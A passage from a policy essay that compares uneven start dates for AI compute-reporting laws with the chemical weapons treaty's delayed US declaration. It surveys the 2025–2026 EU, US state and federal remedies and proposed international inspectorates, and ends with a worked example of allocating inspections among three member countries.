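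The publicly known incidents suggest the opposite, since they happened at OpenAI and Anthropic, which are among the most closely questioned developers in the world. But incidents mostly become public when the company or a victim discloses them, so the absence of known incidents in a jurisdiction where reporting rules start later would be little evidence that none had occurred.

A gap in start dates also makes it easier to under-report in countries that already have a law. Suppose a developer bought chips for 30 units of computing and reported only 22. If an inspector asks about the other eight, the developer can say it shipped those chips to a subsidiary in a country where reporting hasn't started. That claim is hard to disprove without reports from the second country to check it against. A developer could also split one training run between the two countries and report only the part that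 inspectors can see.

Governments may also use the gap as an excuse, as Smithson feared in the chemical case. Baker and colleagues wrote in 2025 that lawmakers in both the United States and China seemed to be retreating from stricter proposals for fear of falling behind. The three bills now before the US Congress suggest that this fear doesn't always deter lawmakers, but one who wants a weaker law can still point to countries that have none.

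### Verification needs the late country's help

Researchers have proposed many ways to check computing across borders, but most assume that the country being checked has agreed. Scher and Thiergart assume strong political will and at least some participation by the monitored countries. Because few companies make the chips, they propose tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres. If fewer countries had large numbers of chips, fewer governments would have to agree.

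Baker and colleagues plan for states that have accepted an agreement but might be determined to cheat. Their six main verification methods include monitoring devices attached to chips, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They describe only national intelligence as something a government might manage alone, and its findings are hard for other countries to check.

Daley's proposal starts with two countries, the United States and China, which would declare large training runs to each other because both prefer early warning to a secret lead. If either expected a lead to be decisive, it would have little reason to join. In practice, other countries that host chips and cloud services would also have to cooperate. Harack's proposal requires a developer or government that wants to prove something, and a secure data centre that both sides oversee.

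A jurisdiction whose reporting rules start later may have agreed to none of this. Outsiders can still use infrared cameras to look for heat from its data centres and estimate their size from power use. But Ansari notes that power readings alone can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. In the example, outsiders might confirm that the missing 40 units exist without learning how they were used.

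### What partial reports are good for

Honest reports from the 60 units still give inspectors a baseline. They show how much power a large training run uses, how long it takes and what traffic it creates between chips. Software for recognising training runs needs correctly labelled examples, which companies can supply by giving inspectors temporary access to their code. But the baseline goes out of date quickly. Ansari cites an estimate that training compute for the leading models has doubled about every six months. At that rate it grows eightfold in 18 months, so inspectors continually need new reports.

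Partial reporting also gives officials practice. The Commerce Department sent American developers a compulsory survey in January 2024, before writing its proposed rule. Ansari takes this as evidence that governments can run a reporting system, although nobody tested whether the survey would have caught a false answer.

Governments can develop verification methods before they agree on a treaty. Daley gives the example of the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades testing ways to detect nuclear explosions. The negotiators of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty later used many of its ideas. AI inspectors don't have two decades, but they can already find out which records a data centre keeps and how often an honest developer's figures disagree. When the first American chemical declaration arrived in 2000, the OPCW had trained inspectors ready to visit the plants within weeks.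 An AI authority could respond as quickly only if it trained inspectors before every country had passed its law.

### How far the chemical comparison goes

The OPCW could assign every chemical plant to one country, because the treaty's reporting duty followed the plant's location. An AI model is harder to assign, because its developer, chips and customers can be in different countries. Suppose an American company trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP on chips in a country without a reporting law and sells it in France. Under a rule like the chemical treaty's, only the country with the chips, which has no reporting law, would have to report the run.

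Other kinds of rule would cover it. The AI Act applies because the company sells the model in France. The American rule of 2024 would have applied because of who the developer was, since it covered companies organised under American law, including their foreign branches, and anyone located in the United States. A subsidiary that was incorporated abroad and also trained abroad would apparently not have been covered.

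One country's delay therefore hides less in AI than it did in chemicals. In 1999 inspectors could not enter any commercial plant in the United States, whoever owned it, because the country lacked the necessary law. A late AI law hides a model completely only if no other country's rules apply to its developer or customers. The comparison with chemicals is least useful for models sold worldwide, and more useful for models that a company trains and uses entirely within one jurisdiction whose law is late.

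It can also be unclear who should report when several countries are involved. Two companies might train a model together on three cloud services in different countries. Each cloud company would see only part of the run, and each developer might leave the report to the other. Daley treats such a run as a problem of accounting and attribution, separate from finding a secret data centre. The chemical inspectors had a simpler job because each batch was produced in a single country.

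Late inspections are also less useful for AI than for chemical plants. Inspectors who reached an American chemical plant in 2000 could still examine equipment that was there in 1997. After a similar delay, an AI developer might have replaced its model several times, and other people might have copies. Daley points out that discovering a forbidden run after someone has copied the model is informative but comes too late to serve as a warning.

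Data centres are more like chemical plants than AI models are. They are large, use a great deal of electricity and stand in one country, so governments could declare them and their chips much as they declare chemical plants. If the country with the most chips were late to declare them, inspectors would face almost the same gap that the OPCW faced in 1999. But chips are easier to move than a chemical reactor, so Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors count the chips and then install cameras to check that they stay.

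## 2025 and 2026: remedies tried and proposed for AI

Inspectors can count the chips in a data centre only if the country that hosts it lets them in. In 2025 and 2026, lawmakers and companies mostly tried remedies that did not need a foreign government's consent. Lawmakers postponed rules, copied them or tried to override them, and companies let outsiders into their laboratories.

These remedies deal with unequal burdens between companies, or between volunteers and everyone else. Nobody designed them for a country that joins a common inspectorate and then passes its reporting law late, because AI has no common inspectorate. If governments create one, the chemical case suggests that some member will pass its law late.

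### Postponing the rule for those who go first

A jurisdiction that legislates early can end the uneven start by delaying its own rules. This relieves its companies of a burden their competitors don't have, without any need to persuade the late jurisdiction.

In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, postponed the AI Act's application dates for "high-risk" systems but left those for general-purpose models unchanged. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the amended articles, including the new dates.

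| Duties | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems in sensitive uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI output, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
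| General-purpose models already on the market by then | 2 August 2027 | Unchanged |

The law firm Steptoe's summary, *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, confirms that the Omnibus did not defer any duties for general-purpose models. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* reports that enforcement of those duties began on schedule. Makers of high-risk systems, however, gained at least another year.

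Lawmakers gave domestic reasons for the delay. Technical standards were late, governments had been slow to set up national authorities, and companies would have paid more to comply without those standards and authorities. The Omnibus therefore provides little evidence about whether postponement would satisfy companies that complain about foreign competitors.

The sixteen-month delay gives companies more time to launch products that may never have to comply, a side effect that would matter for any postponed rule. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its maker significantly changes the design, and the exemption covers new units of the same model. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

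Postponing the rules on training runs would treat companies equally by inspecting none of them. If European countries had held back their chemical declarations until the United States submitted its own in 2000, they would have had no grievance about unequal inspection, but inspectors would have lost access to most of the Schedule 2 plants they were visiting. The United States would also have had less reason to hurry.

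The Omnibus also created a difference between companies with premises in the EU and those without. AI Office officials inspecting a system such as a developer's own chatbot can enter premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms, but only in the EU. A developer with offices in Paris could therefore face an on-site inspection, while a competitor that sells a similar chatbot from Singapore would face only a remote one. If a company refuses an inspection that the Office has ordered, the Office can impose a daily penalty of up to 5% of the company's average daily turnover. For a company with €20 billion in annual turnover, that is about €2.7 million a day.

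### Copying another state's law

New York amended its RAISE Act to use California's test, so a developer can work out once whether both laws apply to it. This removes the difference in thresholds, which was one source of unevenness between companies. Borrowing a test also suits a legislature that has few AI specialists.

New York copied California's test, but its law starts a year later. It also sets a shorter deadline for reporting serious incidents, so a careful developer will probably meet that deadline and send both states the same report.

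Copying can also spread a weak requirement. The blogger thezvi points out in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's law and kept its own separate policy. If three states receive the same minimal document, their reporting is equal, but together they learn hardly more than one state would alone.

A late member of an inspectorate could save some time by copying another member's law. Copying would have saved little time in the American chemical case, because writing the regulations took only 6 of the 34 months and Congress had the text of its act long before passing it.

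### Accepting a report made under another law

California's SB 53 lets the state's Office of Emergency Services recognise a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose standards for reporting safety incidents are at least roughly as strict as California's. A developer can then meet the state's incident-reporting duty by following the federal standard.

The provision covers only incident reports, not safety frameworks, and a report to the AI Office in Brussels doesn't count. It has had little to apply to, because by early December 2026 Congress had passed no law requiring such reports.

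Recognition helps a company that must report the same information to several authorities. It doesn't affect a competitor that reports to none, so it reduces the burden on companies that report early without making inspection more even.

If the United States joined an international inspectorate and Congress was slow to pass a law, the inspectorate could treat an American developer's notification to the AI Office as a provisional declaration until the American one arrived. The AI Office would have to be allowed to share the notification, and inspectors would still need the developer's consent to visit. The inspectorate would still lack declarations from developers that sold nothing in Europe.

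### One code as proof of compliance

Signing the EU's code of practice helps a developer show that it complies with the AI Act. But the European Union notes in the preamble to the Omnibus that such codes do not create a presumption of conformity, so the AI Office can still find that a signatory has broken the law.

Under the code's safety chapter, signatories should normally bring in independent evaluators for each new model in the highest risk category, and are advised to give them at least 20 business days of access. Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's parameters, within five days, and a death within ten days.

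Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. Elon Musk's xAI, which Soares lists as X, accepted only the safety chapter because it thought the copyright provisions went too far.

Meta has to show by other adequate means that it meets the same duties, and the AI Office has to judge evidence that may not follow the code's format. The code therefore makes inspections more comparable among companies that sell in Europe, but the Act already determines which companies are subject to them.

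A developer in a jurisdiction whose rules start later could follow the code before its own government had a law, and would then have much of its paperwork ready. But if it sold nothing in Europe, it could stop at any time, and signing the code would not give inspectors the right to enter a data centre.

### Overriding the states

Under pre-emption, federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. Its supporters want American developers to follow one set of rules instead of up to fifty. House Republicans went further in May 2025 by adding a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI to President Trump's tax bill.

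Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the ban "too blunt", according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*. He warned that states would be unable to act while the country had no national policy to fall back on. Attorneys general from both parties also objected, and in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

Trump then tried to act without Congress. In December 2025 he signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify the ones it considered too burdensome. But a president can't repeal a state law by order, and the laws in California, New York and Illinois still stand.

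LawAI reports that Representative Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat to support a bill that would override state AI laws. He persuaded Representative Trahan to back one, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, but Congress had not passed it by early December 2026.

The dispute is now largely about whether a federal rule should be a minimum or a maximum. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026, accepted federal pre-emption of state law only for the safety functions that the federal law itself covers. In a November essay that thezvi quotes, Amodei wrote that a federal law should mainly set a minimum and that states should be free to go further in most areas. He also wanted companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they had followed the new rules.

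A federal maximum would make the burden on American companies more even, at whatever level Congress chose. The ten-year ban would have done this by stopping the states that had moved first, which could have left the whole country a late jurisdiction until 2035.

A national law would still be useful to an international inspectorate, because three state laws would not produce a complete American declaration. But if Congress cancelled the state rules when it passed a federal law, and the federal duties started 18 months later, developers would have no American reporting duty in between. Congress could avoid that gap by keeping the state rules in force until the federal ones began.

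### Evaluators inside the companies

According to Infosecurity Magazine, the White House accord of September 2026 calls for internal controls, an internal team to test them, an independent board committee to oversee them, and outside auditors. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists Meta and xAI among the signatories. They are the two companies that had refused all or part of the European code.

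The accord was also easier to sign. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord specifies no common auditor or single testing method. Two companies could therefore satisfy it after very different examinations. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

Anthropic and OpenAI have given outsiders much more access. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff had received access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication.

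thezvi praises both companies for this but writes that the access has fallen short of what an employee would have, because the companies have intellectual property to protect. That is a real limit, since an evaluator who can't see how a company trained a model may miss what is wrong with it. Even so, these evaluators can examine models that a company uses only internally, which American authorities have no general power to test.

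The arrangement makes inspection less even for now, because the most open developers get the most scrutiny. Inspection could become more even if competitors copy the arrangement, as OpenAI did within weeks. Amodei, quoted by thezvi, says such practices spread when recruits tell other companies that they chose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, and those companies then take an interest in it.

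Of the remedies tried so far, private evaluation could provide the most information from a jurisdiction that has not yet passed its reporting law, because evaluators need only the company's permission. But an inspectorate would learn only about companies that agree to be evaluated, and it would have to decide whether to accept a private evaluator's findings in place of its own.

### Amodei's plan for compulsory testing

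Amodei wants Congress to require outside checks, because a single company that abandons its voluntary commitments could endanger the public. InfoCom's Greek news report *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) describes the outline he published on 30 November 2026. Government agencies or licensed private organisations would test the most advanced models. Companies would have to assess the risks of training a model, using it internally and releasing it, and would have evaluators on their premises.

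They would also wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to help build its successors. The government could block a model's training or use if its abilities passed certain limits and its safeguards had not kept up. Anthropic itself plans to try a waiting period of only 14 days.

The framework that Anthropic published in June would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. These developers would have to hire an independent evaluator within six months of the rules taking effect.

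This would bring the American compute threshold down to the European one. A large company could no longer train a model with 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, sell it only in the United States and stay below every reporting threshold. The spending test would also cover a laboratory that trains very large models but sells little. Among companies in the United States, this would reduce inspection asymmetry more than any law passed so far.

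The plan's critics disagree about whether AI rules should be stricter or milder. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that some safety experts think the plan would fail to stop the most dangerous advances. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. Trump has argued for milder rules so that China does not catch up.

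thezvi supports compulsory risk reports but doubts that a law could specify them well enough to stop a company like xAI or Meta from gaming them. Anthropic also has a commercial interest here. It already does much of what the plan would require, so the law would change less for Anthropic than for its rivals.

An American reporting law can't make another country pass one. Amodei would instead hold China back by blocking shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment and cutting off remote access to data centres, which would reduce the amount of computing that inspectors can't see. But as InfoCom describes them, these controls don't depend on whether China has a reporting law, so they would give Beijing no reason to adopt one.

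### Certifying countries and closing markets to the rest

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed making trade depend on countries' laws. An International AI Organization would certify countries, and national regulators would deal with companies. To be certified, a country would have to write the agreed standards into its law and show that it could enforce them.

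Countries with certificates would then ban imports of goods made with AI from countries without one. They could also refuse to export AI chips to those countries. In a stronger version, after some lead time, a country would need to have these trade restrictions in its own law to be certified. International penalties usually fail because governments can't agree to impose them together. Trager and colleagues argue that under this scheme, governments would have to coordinate to avoid imposing them.

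Similar arrangements exist in other fields. The American aviation regulator checks whether foreign governments meet international safety standards and can bar their airlines if they don't. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, assesses both whether a country has the right laws and whether its system achieves 11 outcomes. Trager and colleagues also cite research finding that treaties with trade measures are much more likely to have their intended effects.

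Certification deals more directly than the other remedies with a member whose rules start late. The chemical weapons treaty's trade ban did not apply to the United States because it had joined the treaty. A certificate would have depended on US law, so the United States could not have received one before the Commerce Department's rule took effect on 30 December 1999.

It is unclear whether other governments would have refused American chemicals until then, and a similar refusal would be harder with AI. If the United States were the late country, the others would have to do without most of the leading models and any goods whose makers relied on them. Customs officers also can't tell by looking at a machine part whether an uncertified country's model helped to design it. Trager and colleagues mention techniques for marking digital products, but a mark in a design file doesn't carry over to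 the part made from it.

The threat is more believable against a medium-sized country that needs imported chips. In small countries, the organisation could monitor companies on the government's behalf. That would help governments that are late because they lack staff, as many of the chemical treaty's smaller members probably were.

Certification has an advantage over penalties that depend on the United Nations Security Council, because no single country could veto trade restrictions that each government applied under its own law. *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) describes how the OPCW suspended Syria's privileges in 2021, while Russia's support for Syria blocked tougher measures in the Council. A powerful country could still press its trading partners not to apply the restrictions.

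Trager and colleagues wanted governments to agree on the organisation's structure within six months of a summit. More than three years after the proposal, governments have not created the organisation.

### An inspectorate with automatic triggers

*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari at Uppsala University, proposes an inspectorate organised like the OPCW. The paper draws on a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties. In treaties between two countries, the parties nearly always inspected each other. Treaties with many members used an organisation's inspectors 47.4% of the time, about ten times as often as two-party treaties did.

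Their inspectorate would monitor AI computing continuously, using data on electricity grids, chip exports and cloud use. It would send inspectors when something looked wrong or a member asked, and routinely to the largest sites. An unexplained pattern in the data could automatically trigger a challenge inspection, without one government having to accuse another. The chemical treaty's procedure depends on such an accusation, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that countries rarely use these procedures against a violator with a powerful ally.

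The proposal does not provide for a member that legislates late, but parts of it would help. Chip-exporting countries could report how many chips went to the late member even if that member reported nothing. Grid and cloud data would be harder to get, because companies in that country hold much of the data and would have no duty to hand it over. Undeclared data centres might set off the automatic trigger repeatedly while inspectors still had no working rules for entering a private site.

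An AI inspectorate could also encourage members to bring their reporting laws into force by reserving help with peaceful uses of AI for those that had done so. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) notes that the OPCW helps its members with peaceful uses of chemistry, which encourages countries to join. Such help might matter to a country with little AI industry, but probably not to the United States or China.

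Inspectors would be scarce, so the organisation would soon have to decide what to do with the visits it had planned for a late member. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of international inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

### The chemical compromise with three AI members

Suppose countries A, B and C join an inspectorate that can make 60 inspections a year. A and B report on time, but C has not passed its reporting law.

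A and B each have 40 data centres large enough for a training run above the threshold, and inspectors have already visited 30 in each. The inspectorate believes C also has about 40. Following the OPCW's compromise for 2000, it reserves 20 first visits for C this year and fixes return visits to A and B at eight. Visits that C can't receive go to smaller data centres, which matter because a developer can spread one training run over several of them.

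In the middle column below, C passes its law in time to report in July and can host two visits a month after that.

| Type of visit | C reports in January | C reports in July | C reports nothing this year |
|---|---|---|---|
| First visits to large sites in C | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| First visits to large sites in A and B | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Return visits to large sites in A and B | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Smaller sites in A and B | 12 | 20 | 32 |
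| Total | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Total in A and B | 40 | 48 | 60 |

Fixing the number of return visits protects the 60 sites that inspectors already know from extra inspections, however late C is. Each has a 13% chance of a return visit. If the inspectorate used C's 20 visits to revisit these sites instead, there would be 28 return visits, and the chance would rise to 47%.

The compromise does much less to protect A and B as countries. In 2000 the reassigned visits could go only to countries that had received no Schedule 2 inspections in the previous two years. Here A and B are the only reporting members and both have already been inspected, so no country qualifies. Under a strict reading of that rule, C's 20 visits would lapse, leaving a third of the inspectorate's capacity unused. If the rule is relaxed, as in the right-hand column, A and B receive a combined 60 visits instead of 40. The OPCW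 could avoid this choice because it had more than a hundred members, many with few or no inspections.

Limiting return visits would also do more damage in AI. With eight return visits a year across 60 sites, inspectors would return to a given data centre about once every seven and a half years. In that time, it could have replaced its chips and trained many generations of models. The inspectorate would need cameras or other remote monitoring between visits, and the treaty would have to specify whether these counted towards the limit.

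Inspectors also could not make up for the delay when C finally reported. They could count its chips, but the runs from the months before would be over, and the companies might have deleted their records. C could prevent some of this by passing a short law, as soon as it joined, that required companies to keep records of large runs. The AI Omnibus gives the AI Office a comparable power to order companies to retain documents about certain AI systems. C's parliament might pass such a law sooner than a full inspection regime, although the American chemical act was delayed for reasons that had little to do with its length.

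Developers in A and B could also move their training to C while C had no such law, and they could do so faster than a chemical company could have moved a plant. The inspectorate would then visit data centres in A and B whose most important work had moved to C.

In other respects an AI inspectorate would be better placed than the OPCW was. The OPCW reserved nearly twice as many visits for American plants as it probably needed, because it had no declaration showing how many plants there were. An AI inspectorate could use chip exports and electricity consumption to better estimate how many data centres C has.

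The inspectorate could also examine some of C's companies without waiting for C's rules to start. Suppose those companies sell nine models in A and B, and the laws there cover foreign sellers, as the EU's does. The inspectorate could use nine of the 20 visits missed in C to test those models, and the other 11 to inspect smaller data centres in A and B, which would then host 51 visits instead of 60. Some of the extra inspections would then fall on C's companies, which could complain to the government responsible for the delay. The inspectorate still could not test models that those companies trained and used only within C.
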